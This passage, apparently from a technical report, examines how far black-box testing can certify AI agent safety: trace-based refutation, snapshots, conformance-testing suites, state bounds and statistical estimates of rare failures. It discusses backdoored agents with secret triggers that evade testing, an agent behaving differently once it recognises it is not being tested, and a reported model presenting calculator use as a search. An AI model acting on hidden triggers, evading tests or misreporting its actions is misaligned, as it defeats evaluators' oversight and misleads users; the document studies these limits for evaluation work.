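Two runs can refute the requirement that an agent must not be able both to write and to delete at the start of a session. If one run begins with *write* and the other with *delete*, the agent had both options, because both runs start from the same state. The requirement that the agent must not have both options after reading a file is harder to refute. The runs *read write* and *read delete* are not enough, because *read* may have led to a different state each time, with only one of the two options open in each.

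The two runs are enough if *read* is deterministic, meaning that from any given state it always leads to equivalent states. A monitor with one run can refute requirements built from "after every such action", "and" and "always". Achilleos and colleagues prove more generally that a monitor with several runs can also refute requirements containing "or", provided that every action leading up to the "or" is deterministic. If the internal steps that the monitor can record are deterministic as well, it can refute no other requirements. They also show how a formula's structure limits the number of runs a monitor needs.

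The rule can apply to an agent that is only partly deterministic. Achilleos and colleagues apply it to actor systems, programs that communicate by messages. In these systems, sending or receiving a particular message is usually deterministic, but passing on a newly created private address is not. Similarly, the code that passes an agent's tool calls to the file system may be deterministic even if the language model is not.

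A snapshot lets the evaluator run the agent more than once from the same state, without assuming that the agent reached that state deterministically. If the evaluator takes a snapshot just after *read*, and one copy then writes while another deletes, the two runs together refute the harder requirement. The evaluator can also influence the outcome by blocking actions, whereas a passive monitor may see the agent do the same thing in every run.

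Neither restarts nor copies remove the other restriction in the theorem. No set of traces can show that an agent *cannot* do something, because an agent with an extra branch could have produced the same traces. For this reason, no set of traces can refute AG EF *stop*.

One remedy is to record, along with the trace, steps that the system could or could not have taken at a given moment. Achilleos and colleagues describe earlier work by Aceto and others that takes this approach. Such a record reveals something about the system's internal states, so the test is no longer fully black-box. For an AI agent, the evaluator might get part of the record from the software that decides which tool calls to permit.

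### Saving and restoring an AI agent

An AI agent is easier to copy than most machines. The language model's weights normally stay the same while the agent runs, and the information carried from one call to the next is mostly text. An evaluator can capture most of the agent's state in a snapshot by saving this text, the variables of the surrounding software and the contents of the sandbox.

In Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in 2025, one language model audits another by playing the user and inventing the results of tool calls. The auditor can return the conversation to an earlier point and try something different. Because it invents the tool results, there are no real files or services to restore, but the branches show only what the agent does in an invented environment.

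Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, has a function called *fork* that runs several continuations on separate copies of a task's state, including its message history. Copying the messages does not restore a file that a tool has deleted, so to compare branches that change files, the evaluator also has to copy the sandbox, for example by saving a virtual machine image.

A snapshot that leaves out part of the agent's state can reverse the result of a test. Suppose the company hosting the model hides the model's reasoning, and the model decides in that reasoning, just after *read*, to delete the file. If the evaluator saves only the visible conversation, each copy makes the decision again, and some stop while others delete the file. The evaluator wrongly concludes that the agent had not yet decided. A host that keeps other memories of the session, or switches to a new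 version of the model between copies, causes similar errors.

Saving too much can be just as misleading. If the snapshot includes the random number generator's state and every copy starts from it, all the copies of an undecided agent will make the same choice. The figure of 1 in 512 applies only if each copy gets fresh random numbers. The evaluator therefore has to restore everything that records past choices, but not the generator's state.

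Outside services are harder to restore. An email remains sent after the evaluator rolls back the agent, and a payment service may reject the second copy's request because it has already processed the first. Copies that share a database can also interfere with each other. If the first copy deletes a file, the second cannot, and the evaluator may mistake this for the result of a choice the agent had already made. The evaluator can avoid these problems by using simulated services and copying them along with the agent.

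The people an agent interacts with cannot be copied. A user who has approved one deletion remembers that and may answer differently when a second copy of the agent asks. The evaluator can replay the user's recorded answer as long as the copy asks the same question. Once it asks something else, a script or another model has to stand in for the user, and the results show how the agent behaves with the substitute.

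### States the evaluator never reaches

Even with perfect snapshots, an evaluator can test a nested claim only at the states they save. For AG EF *stop*, the evaluator can save the agent's state and run copies from it. If a copy stops, this confirms with certainty that EF *stop* holds at that state. If no copy stops, the evaluator has only statistical evidence that the agent cannot stop from there. A run that eventually stops already confirms EF *stop* for every state along the way, so copies are most useful at states after which the original run did not stop.

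The "always" in the requirement also covers states that no run has visited. Suppose the evaluator saves H after each of its first 50 *work* steps. With the same odds as before, H has entered the trap by then only about 5% of the time. In the other 95% of cases, a stop is reachable from all 50 snapshots, and the evaluator can confirm this by running enough copies of each, even though H violates the requirement.

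A copy may enter the trap after it starts running from its snapshot, but the evaluator can recognise this only by testing the new state, which takes more time or more copies. A requirement with several alternating quantifiers needs copies of copies. Making k copies at each of d levels requires k^d runs, so ten copies at each of four levels require 10,000 runs from one starting state.

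## How many tests an exhaustive suite needs

An evaluator can rule out unsafe behavior in unvisited states if they know the maximum number of states the agent can have. Suppose the agent has at most n states. If it can reach a state where it can leak a credential, the shortest path there visits no state twice, so it has at most n − 1 steps. If the evaluator tries every sequence of up to n − 1 actions and *leak* never becomes available, they have proved AG ¬*leak*.

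This proof assumes that the agent has finitely many states, the evaluator knows an upper bound on their number, the evaluator can reset the agent before each test, and repeating a test often enough reveals every possible outcome. The last of these, which testers call the complete testing assumption, matters only for nondeterministic systems. *Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) makes the first three assumptions and also requires the system to be deterministic. Its tester offers one action at a time and sees whether it occurs. A refused action leaves the state unchanged.

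Without a bound on the number of states the agent can have, no finite set of tests is exhaustive. If the longest test has N inputs, an agent could behave correctly for N inputs and leak a credential straight afterwards.

### The W-method on a three-state machine

Trying every sequence is wasteful if the evaluator has a full specification of the correct behaviour. In the 1970s Vasilevskii and Chow independently found a more economical method, now known as the W-method. It applies to deterministic machines that respond to each input with an output. For an agent, the inputs might be messages and tool results, and the outputs its actions. Vaandrager, in *A New Perspective on Conformance Testing Based on Apartness*, illustrates the method with this specification:

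| State | On input a | On input b |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | Output 0, go to s1 | Output 1, go to s2 |
| s1 | Output 1, go to s0 | Output 1, go to s2 |
| s2 | Output 0, go to s0 | Output 1, go to s1 |

The evaluator builds each test from three parts:

1. *Reach a state.* The machine starts in s0, input a takes it to s1, and input b takes it to s2.
2. *Try an input.* From each of these states, the evaluator tries a and b.
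3. *Identify the state that follows.* The inputs aa produce 01 from s0, 10 from s1 and 00 from s2, so they reveal which state the machine was in.

The evaluator also applies aa directly after the first part to check that the three states exist. This gives seven different input sequences, but three are prefixes of longer ones, so four tests remain.

| Test | Correct output | Step that the last two outputs check |
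|---|---|---|
| aaaa | 0101 | a leads from s1 to s0 |
| abaa | 0100 | b leads from s1 to s2 |
| baaa | 1001 | a leads from s2 to s0 |
| bbaa | 1110 | b leads from s2 to s1 |

The shorter sequences inside these tests check the two steps out of s0. Suppose a faulty implementation stays in s1 on input b. It produces the correct output 1 at that step, so the fault is not visible yet, but the test abaa gives 0110 instead of 0100.

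If an implementation has at most three states and passes all four tests, it is equivalent to the specification. It gives three different responses to aa, so it must have exactly three states, and the tests have checked every step out of each one.

Equivalent deterministic systems satisfy the same CTL formulas, so for these systems the suite can certify any CTL requirement that the specification meets, including AG EF *stop*. For nondeterministic systems, a complete suite establishes less. The agents G and H from the shutdown example have at most three states each, yet tests cannot tell them apart, even if the tester can assume that bound and repeat the tests without limit.

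### The price of each extra state

An implementation may have more states than its specification. An extra state can behave like a specified one for the first few inputs, so the tests need longer input sequences to tell them apart. To allow for k extra states, the evaluator replaces the single input in the second part with every sequence of up to k + 1 inputs.

For the machine above, each extra state doubles the number of tests. With 20 possible inputs, it would multiply the number by 20.

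| Extra states allowed | Tests for the machine above | Approximate tests for a three-state machine with 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 60 |
| 1 | 8 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 16 | 24,000 |
| 5 | 128 | 192 million |
| 10 | 4,096 | 614 trillion |

The last column assumes that one input sequence is enough to tell the three states apart, as in the example.

Nondeterminism increases the number of runs needed because the evaluator has to repeat every test. Suppose each of the 24,000 tests has one outcome that occurs in 1% of runs. Running every test a thousand times takes 24 million runs, and on average about one of these outcomes would still never appear.

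### The combination lock

Choosing tests more cleverly cannot avoid the need for exponentially many of them, because of the combination lock, a kind of machine that Moore described in 1956. Its states are arranged in a row. In each state, one input moves the machine a step forward and every other input sends it back to the start.

Suppose an agent has 20 possible tool calls and leaks a credential only after one particular sequence of six. Seven states are enough to model this behavior, but there are 20^6, or 64 million, sequences to test. At one a minute, testing them all would take about 122 years. A thousand sandboxes running in parallel would finish in about 45 days, but they would need about 49 years if the sequence were eight calls long.

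Peled and colleagues prove that no testing strategy avoids this. Suppose a tester examines a harmless agent that accepts every call, and declares it safe after fewer than 64 million calls. Then at least one sequence of six calls never occurred during the tests. A lock with that sequence as its combination would have responded the same way to every call, so the tester would have declared it safe too. Testing the sequences one by one takes six calls each, so overlapping them saves at most a factor of six.

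The combination is hard to find, but anyone who knows or guesses the six calls can demonstrate the leak in one run.

Combination locks are also unusual. Peled and colleagues show that in almost all large machines with randomly chosen transitions and outputs, a tester can find an existing error in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the machine's size. This is encouraging for finding accidental faults, but less so for deliberate ones, since someone who plants a secret trigger in an agent is building a combination lock. If the tester finds no error, proving that there is none still takes exponentially many steps.

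### Learning a model while checking it

An evaluator of an AI agent rarely has a full specification to compare it with. Black-box checking, the method that Peled and colleagues propose, needs only the requirement and a bound n on the number of states. It builds a model of the system as it goes:

1. A learning algorithm by Dana Angluin chooses input sequences, observes the responses and proposes a model.
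2. A model checker looks for a violation of the requirement in the model. If it finds one, the tester tries the same sequence on the real system. Either the system violates the requirement too, or the difference helps to correct the model.
3. If the model meets the requirement, the tester uses the tests of Vasilevskii and Chow to compare it with the system. The tester first assumes that the system has no more states than the model, then allows one more, and so on up to n. Any difference leads to a better model. If there is none, the system meets the requirement.

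The published method applies to linear-time requirements, which a single sequence can violate. For a CTL formula such as AG EF *stop*, the evaluator could wait until the comparison has succeeded for n states and then check the final model against the formula.

If an agent is known to have at most n states, even an unfinished run can refute AG(*start* → AF *report*), the requirement that the agent always eventually reports back. Suppose the agent repeats a cycle of actions n + 1 times without reporting. It must have begun two of the repetitions in the same state, so it can repeat the cycle forever without ever reporting.

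The number of test steps depends on whether the system has an error. Let l be the number of states in the smallest model equivalent to the system, and p the number of inputs. If there is an error, the number of steps grows roughly as l³p^l. If there is none, the tester needs about l³p^(n−l+1) more steps to rule out larger systems. For a system with three states, 20 inputs and a bound n of ten, these terms are 216,000 and 690 billion, leaving out constant factors, so most of the steps go into ruling out states the system does not have.

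If the evaluator has no bound, they can run the method for as long as time permits. They can then conclude only that either the system meets the requirement, or both the system and its shortest violation exceed a certain size.

Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*, tested black-box checking on 77 systems, simulated from models that earlier researchers had learned from network protocols and industrial controllers. The average size ranged from about 8 states for Bluetooth devices to 433 for the controllers. Black-box checking found an average of 278 of the 310 known violations of safety properties per repetition of the experiment. Where the full model could also be learned, finding a violation took on average 3% of the queries needed to learn it.

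The saving almost disappears when there is no violation to find. For fully learned systems that met at least one of their requirements, black-box checking needed on average 92% as many queries as full learning. This figure excludes the final comparison with the real system, because Pellen and colleagues already knew the correct models and could stop as soon as the learned model matched. An evaluator of an unknown agent cannot do this. Pellen and colleagues tested only safety properties because they consider it typically unrealistic to assume a known bound on the number of states.

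### Bounding depth instead of size

Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, also doubt that a tester can sensibly set a small upper bound on the number of states in a black box, since one extra yes-or-no variable in a program can double that number. They propose assuming instead that every state of the implementation lies within k inputs of the end of some known scenario. These scenarios are usually the sequences that reach each state of the specification.

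This allows many more states. In Vaandrager and Melse's example, a learned model of FreeBSD's TCP server has 55 states and 13 inputs. With k = 2, implementations that fit the assumption can have up to 9,309 states. Under the older analysis, the same tests covered implementations with at most 57 states.

The improvement needs no new tests. Vaandrager and Melse prove that the W-method and several of its refinements already detect every fault in the larger class. Three other well-known methods, which leave out some tests to save effort, can miss faults in that class.

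The number of tests still grows exponentially with k, and the combination lock remains just as hard to test. If the only known scenario is the initial state, the seven-state lock fits the assumption only when k is at least six. But the evaluator now has to defend a claim about how far a fault can lie from familiar behaviour, which may be easier than defending one about the total number of states.

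### Whether a language model has a usable bound

In principle, a language model has finitely many states because its context window, the text it can take into account at once, is finite. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens is equivalent to a Markov chain with about T^K states. If the vocabulary and the window are both 100,000 tokens, that is about 10^500,000 states.

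Most of these contexts are nonsense. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) suggests counting only plausible text, which gives about T·b^(K−1) states if b tokens can reasonably follow any given text. With b = 10, the number falls to about 10^100,004, still far more than any test suite could cover.

Many contexts may lead to the same behaviour, and Peled and colleagues point out that the bound needs to cover only the distinctions that matter to the requirement. For a requirement about deletion, an agent might therefore act like a machine with ten states. But black-box tests cannot establish this, because an agent with a secret trigger would look the same until someone entered the trigger.

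Bounding depth instead also leaves too many tests to run. If each input is a message of 100 tokens, there are 10^500 possible inputs, more than any evaluator could try.

### Automata learned from agents

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) learned much smaller models from recorded runs of AI agents. They used twelve public datasets, which include coding, web, desktop and customer-service agents, and the resulting automata have between 7 and 43 states. In every dataset, the automata allowed an average of at least 99.7% of the steps in new runs. In the eight datasets where the researchers also tested runs with the steps shuffled, the automata rejected at least 99.9% of them. A language model given the learned probabilities and common continuations predicted the next action correctly between 45.6% and 100% of the time, depending on the dataset.

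These sizes don't show that the agents have few states, because Cho and colleagues merge all points in the runs that follow the same kind of action. Each automaton therefore has one state for each kind of action and one for the start, so its state records only the last action. Suppose a file agent sometimes writes a log entry between approval and deletion, and also writes to files without any approval. The automaton merges the situations after both writes, so it allows deletion in either case and cannot represent the requirement A[¬*delete* W *approved*].

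The method also discards a step between two kinds of action if it occurs only once in the data, unless it is the only way to continue. If an agent deleted a file straight after reading it in one of 10,000 runs, the model would omit that step. Omitting rare steps is reasonable for prediction but unsuitable for certifying that something never happens. Cho and colleagues describe their automata as models of the observed runs, not of the agent that generated them.

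In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) use a learning algorithm that can keep more of the history. They recorded 20 runs of a hacking agent on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable computers, had a language model sort the commands and responses into categories, and learned a Markov chain for each computer. One chain has 57 states and another has 41. The researchers tested whether the chains could guide weaker models, but not whether they predicted new runs. With step-by-step suggestions from the chains, a 14-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 1.7% to 38.3%.

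In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) fitted Markov chains to half of the runs in each of seven controlled datasets and used them to predict how often the other half would succeed within a given number of steps. The largest error was 5.3 percentage points. They left raw runs from the standard benchmarks SWE-bench and τ-bench for future work.

None of these models provides the missing state bound, because all three were built from recorded runs, without choosing inputs to look for hidden states. Any state that no run visited is therefore missing from the model.

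### Testing the surrounding software exhaustively

The software around the language model is a better candidate for exhaustive testing. Cho and colleagues found that the automata for four language models on a customer-service benchmark had nearly the same states and shared most of their steps. They take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the order of actions more than the choice of model does.

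Suppose a permission gate receives every tool call from the model and blocks deletion unless the user has approved it. The evaluator can test the gate by itself, sending it tool calls and user replies directly. The model's choices then become test inputs, so a complete suite covers any tool calls the model might make.

If the gate's specification has three states and 20 inputs, and the evaluator allows for two extra states, the earlier table gives about 24,000 tests, which take four minutes at 100 a second. But ten yes-or-no variables in the code could produce 1,024 states, so the evaluator has to read the code to justify a bound of two extra states. The result also covers only the calls that pass through the gate. If the agent can delete a file with a shell command that the gate does not inspect, the suite does not certify that the agent never deletes files without approval.

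## Putting a probability on what was not seen

No evaluator can test a language model exhaustively, so a certificate for the model itself can state that failures are rare but cannot rule them out. Such a certificate doesn't require a bound on the number of states, but it does require assumptions about how the test runs relate to each other and to future runs in actual use.

### What a clean record supports

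Suppose each run of an agent leaks a credential with the same probability p, independently of the other runs. The chance that n runs all pass without a leak is (1 − p)^n. The evaluator can rule out every value of p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the largest value that remains:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 3,000 runs without a leak, we can say with 95% confidence that the agent leaks in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs.

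| Leak rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time at one minute a run in 1,000 sandboxes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 2 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 5.7 years |

The 95% describes the method rather than the particular agent, in that any agent that leaks more often than 1 in 1,000 runs has less than a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a leak. An evaluator who repeats the 3,000 runs until a batch is clean loses this protection, since an agent that leaks exactly 1 time in 1,000 has about an even chance of producing a clean batch within 14 attempts. The evaluator also has to restart the count whenever the developer changes the agent.

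Repeated runs may not be independent. If the 3,000 runs are 100 repetitions of each of 30 tasks, and the agent either always or never leaks on a given task, the evaluator has only 30 independent observations. The limit is then 9.5% of tasks, not 0.1% of runs. Even if the runs are independent, an evaluator whose leak detector catches only 80% of leaks needs about 3,750 clean runs to support the 0.1% limit.

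Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument about aircraft and other life-critical systems in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluding that testing cannot establish the failure rates such systems need. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, a single computer would have to run without failing for about 340,000 years. Running several separately written versions side by side does not help, because engineers would have to show that the versions fail independently, which again takes too much testing.

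*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows how to calculate the chance that future runs will be clean from a clean test record. If the evaluator considers every value of p equally likely before testing, the chance that the next m runs are clean after n clean ones is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 3,000 clean runs, there is about a 50% chance that the next 3,000 will all be clean, and about a 1% chance that the next 300,000 will be.

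Evaluators can run thousands of copies of an AI agent at once, but popular agents also run very often. To have 95% confidence that an agent has at least a 95% chance of never leaking in a million uses, an evaluator needs about 58 million test runs without a leak.

### Formulas with probabilities

Probabilistic CTL (PCTL) replaces "on some path" and "on all paths" with a probability. For example, P≥0.999[G≤50 ¬*leak*] requires that *leak* stay unavailable for 50 steps with probability at least 0.999. A black-box evaluator has to measure those steps in visible actions.

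Even a requirement that is met with probability 1 may not be met on all paths. Agent G from the shutdown example can in principle work forever without making a stop available, so AF *stop* is false. But if each *work* step from its working state makes a stop available with probability 0.1, then G will eventually make a stop available with probability 1.

Statistical model checking tests such formulas on a sample of runs. *Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems* (Sen, Viswanathan and Agha, 2004) covers the case where an observer has recorded runs of a system but cannot control it. Its algorithm reports whether the runs support the formula, count against it or leave it undecided, and how strong the evidence is. *Probabilistic Verification for "Black-Box" Systems* (Younes, 2005) extends the approach to a wider class of systems.

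An evaluator who can order new runs does not have to fix the number in advance. Suppose they want to accept agents that leak at most once in 2,000 runs and reject those that leak at least once in 1,000, with a 5% risk of error either way. They can use Abraham Wald's sequential test, which tracks how much more likely the results are at the higher rate than at the lower one. This ratio starts at 1. Each leak doubles it, and each clean run lowers it by about 0.05%. The evaluator rejects the agent if the ratio reaches 19 and accepts it if the ratio falls to 1/19. Five leaks in the first 1,000 runs are enough to reject the agent. Accepting it takes about 5,900 runs if there are no leaks, and about 1,400 more for each leak.

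Nested formulas are harder. Consider

P≥0.99[X P≥0.9[F≤10 *stop*]]

The formula requires that, if the agent's first step is to read a file, there is at least a 99% chance that this step leads to a state from which a stop has at least a 90% chance of becoming available within ten steps. One agent always reaches a state where a stop has exactly a 90% chance of becoming available in that time. A second agent reaches one of two states: in 90% of its runs, a state where a stop is certain to become available in that time, and in the other 10%, a state where this is impossible. A stop becomes available within ten steps in 90% of runs for both agents, but only the first satisfies the formula.

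The inner formula is about the probability of a stop from one particular state. Each run provides only one continuation from that state, so the evaluator needs several runs from the same snapshot. An observer with only recorded runs would have to recognise when two of them had passed through the same state.

If a stop becomes available in all 29 copies run from a snapshot, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the probability of a stop becoming available from that snapshot is at least 0.9. To test the whole formula, about 314 separate snapshots must pass, which takes about 9,100 runs. Without the inner probability, the evaluator would need only 299 runs. An agent that only just satisfies the formula will usually fail this test, so the evaluator needs a larger sample and a less strict rule for passing to avoid rejecting it.

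### Triggers that are rare in testing and common in use

All these calculations assume that the agent meets the same mix of situations in testing and in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how far off an estimate can be when the mix differs. The paper considers an unsafe model that misbehaves only on certain trigger inputs and is indistinguishable from a safe model on all others. An input is a trigger with probability at most ε in testing and at least δ in use. For example, developers might rarely test a self-driving car in snow, while a customer drives it only in snow.

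Let L be the difference in average harm between trigger inputs and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. A passive evaluator draws m test inputs at random and estimates the average harm in use. Srivastava proves that, for any method of estimation, the expected error on either the safe or the unsafe model is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

In the proof, the two models' average harm in use differs by at least δL, so an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least δL/2. With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, no test input is a trigger, and the evaluator has no evidence about which model is being tested. If the two models are equally likely, the evaluator then picks the wrong side half the time, which gives the remaining factor of 1/2.

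Take ε = 0.00001, m = 10,000, δ = 0.2 and L = 1. The chance that no test hits a trigger is about 90%, so the expected error is at least 0.05 × 0.905, or about 0.045. This bound is conservative. An evaluator with no evidence who has to choose between a harm of 0 and a harm of 0.2 is off by 0.1 on average, which raises the bound to about 0.09. After 10,000 clean runs, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 3 failures in 10,000, which is correct for the test inputs, but in use the unsafe model fails 2,000 times in 10,000.

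An adaptive evaluator chooses each input in the light of earlier results. Here Srivastava scatters the triggers by a random rule, so that every input the evaluator might choose has the same probability ε of being one. The expected error in the worst case is then at least

(εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same numbers, this is only about 0.000002. The bound contains ε rather than δ because triggers scattered in this way are, on average, as rare in use as in testing.

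Srivastava remarks that a large gap between ε and δ then depends on a cryptographic assumption. The construction uses a function that only someone with a secret key can invert in a reasonable time. The key holder can produce triggers at will, so every input in use can be a trigger. An evaluator without the key has almost no chance of finding any. The evaluator must also be unable to compute the function in the forward direction, since that would be enough to construct a trigger.

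Srivastava gives a sufficient sample size for an evaluator who can look inside the model with a probe that detects the trigger state. The size is (18/(γ²r²)) ln(12/η), where γ is the probe's true-positive rate plus its true-negative rate minus 1, r is the acceptable error, and η is the acceptable chance of exceeding that error.

These worst-case results show that some model would defeat the evaluator, not that developers are likely to train one. Like the combination lock, the unsafe model gives no hint of its trigger until someone finds it. By contrast, a real car that fails in snow might already brake a little late on wet roads, and an evaluator who thinks of snow can test in snow. The most worrying natural trigger is the agent's recognition that it is not being tested, because adding more tests of the same kind does not make that trigger more common.

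### At least once and every time

Developers often run an agent k times on each task and report the share of tasks on which it succeeds at least once and the share on which it succeeds every time. One success proves that the agent *may* pass the task, but success in all k runs is only evidence that it *must* pass, since the next run could fail.

The two figures together give information that an average success rate does not. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of runs. The first has a 90% chance of success on every task, while the second always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and never on the tenth. Over eight tries, the first agent succeeds at least once on practically every task but succeeds every time on only 43% of them. For the second agent, both figures are 90%.

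Yao and colleagues made the stricter figure a standard measure for agents in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Agents built on GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed fewer than half of the tasks on a single try, and they succeeded on all eight tries for fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks.

Models have improved greatly since then, but the stricter figure still falls quickly as the number of tries grows. An agent with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would succeed on all eight tries for only 78% of tasks.

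A safety evaluator usually wants to know whether a harmful action occurs at least once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass their safety training. It compared one reply, generated by always taking the most likely next token, with 10,000 randomly sampled replies.

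| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is very sensitive to grading mistakes. A language model decided which replies were harmful, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such graders make mistakes. If a grader wrongly flags just one harmless reply in 10,000, it will flag at least one reply to 63% of requests even when the tested model is perfectly safe. When certification depends on one failure in thousands of runs, a person should read that run before the evaluator decides.

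### Forecasting failures from small samples

Some newer methods estimate failure rates well below what an evaluator could measure by counting failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that the model responds to each test query in the undesired way, even when that probability is tiny. They then use the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest one in a much larger set of queries.

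The prediction relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score, −log(−log p). For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line once the score is high enough. The team fits this line to the ten highest scores and extends it, for instance from the worst query in 1,000 to the worst in 100,000.

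In tests with requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, 86% of the forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% were. Some misses were much larger, and the average error was a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low, so a certificate based on them would understate the risk.

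Jones and colleagues assume that queries in testing and in use come from the same distribution. Even then, a small test set may miss a rare kind of query on which the model often fails. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026) shows that their forecasting method tends to overestimate the risk but can underestimate it in this situation. An evaluator who relies on these forecasts therefore has to argue that the test set covers the important kinds of query.

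Another approach is to make failures more common and then correct for the change. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activations to produce an unsafe version, sample replies from it, and weight each reply by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If a harmful reply is 1,000 times more likely from the unsafe version, it counts as a thousandth of a reply. With 500 samples they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, reduce the number of samples needed by blending the output probabilities of Qwen 3 4B with those of a less safe variant.

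*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) applies the idea to models that developers have fine-tuned to make a failure rarer. The method reverses the effect of the fine-tuning, and continues in the same direction beyond the original model, until the failure is common enough to count. It uses one batch of about 1,000 graded runs to calculate both the failure rate and how quickly that rate changes as the fine-tuning is reversed, then extrapolates back to the fine-tuned model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, and the method worked for rates down to about 1 in 100,000.

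These methods need the model's weights or its complete token probabilities, so a black-box evaluator cannot use them. They can also miss failures that the altered model does not reproduce. Reichherzer and colleagues found that reweighting sometimes went badly wrong on longer pieces of code, where failures take several forms.

Snapshots let an evaluator estimate how often rare failures occur without altering the model. Suppose an agent leaks a credential only after three unlikely steps, each with a probability of 1 in 100, so that a leak occurs once in a million runs. The evaluator makes 1,000 runs, and about ten reach the first step. They save a snapshot of each of those ten at that step, start 100 new runs from each snapshot, and do the same at the second step. After 3,000 runs, they multiply the three observed fractions to estimate the leak rate, typically to within a factor of two. Direct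 testing with 3,000 runs would show no leak 99.7% of the time. However, the evaluator must know which steps lead to a leak, and the estimate omits any leak that happens another way.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a similar method for text. They repeatedly shift the sampling budget to the partial outputs that seem most likely to end in failure, which they identify from the model's internal representations. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only prompts and responses. They search for prompts that cause increasingly extreme behaviour, such as ever longer replies, and multiply the probabilities of the successive stages, in some cases with as few as 200 evaluations. Applying this method to a leak, which either happens or does not, would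 first require a measure of how close a run came to leaking. Eshra and colleagues also draw their prompts from an artificial distribution, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use.

The most direct way to make testing resemble use is to test on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier OpenAI model and had the new model write the next reply. They predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 and compared them with the rates after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. Williams and colleagues could compare the method with OpenAI's existing tests in 13 cases where the rate of a misbehaviour changed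 by at least half. The method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the existing tests did so in 7.

The forecasting record is weaker for individual rates. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was in forecasting how often a model would use its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments. They calculate that with a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

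Outside evaluators do not have OpenAI's conversations. When Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Neither source helps with very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A sample of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in ten million.

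## Where an AI agent's interface differs from a transition system

Failure-trace tests, exhaustive suites and failure rates all assume the test hypothesis, that some transition system correctly describes the agent. A coffee machine has a few obvious actions, such as taking a coin or serving tea. An AI agent produces text and tool calls, so the evaluator has to decide which outputs count as which action, what counts as a refusal, and whether the agent has changed since it was tested.

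| What the theory supposes | What happens with a deployed agent | Effect on what tests can show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can refuse an action | The model always outputs something, but its software can refuse | Tests of the model lose most refusals, while tests of the software keep them |
| Blocking an action leaves the agent's state unchanged | A blocked call usually returns an error message, which the model reads | What follows a block may be a reaction to it |
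| Each action has a fixed label | A judge sorts text and tool calls into labels | A violation disappears if it shares a label with something harmless |
| The tester sees every action that the requirement mentions | Scripts and outside services can act without an entry in the log | Clean logs do not support "never" |
| Repeated runs eventually show every outcome | Server load changes outputs and may differ between testing and use | Failure rates may not carry over, but deterministic serving would make one run per test enough |
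| Every test starts from the same state | The agent may remember earlier sessions | Tests with a cleared memory cover only first sessions |
| The system stays the same | Providers update, misroute or substitute models | A result can stop applying without any visible sign |
| The tester examines the whole system | The agent may work in a team | Results for one agent do not carry over to the team |

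### Silence in place of refusal

A language model may comply with a request, decline it, ask a question or write nonsense, but it always replies, so it hardly ever refuses in the theory's sense of having no step to take.

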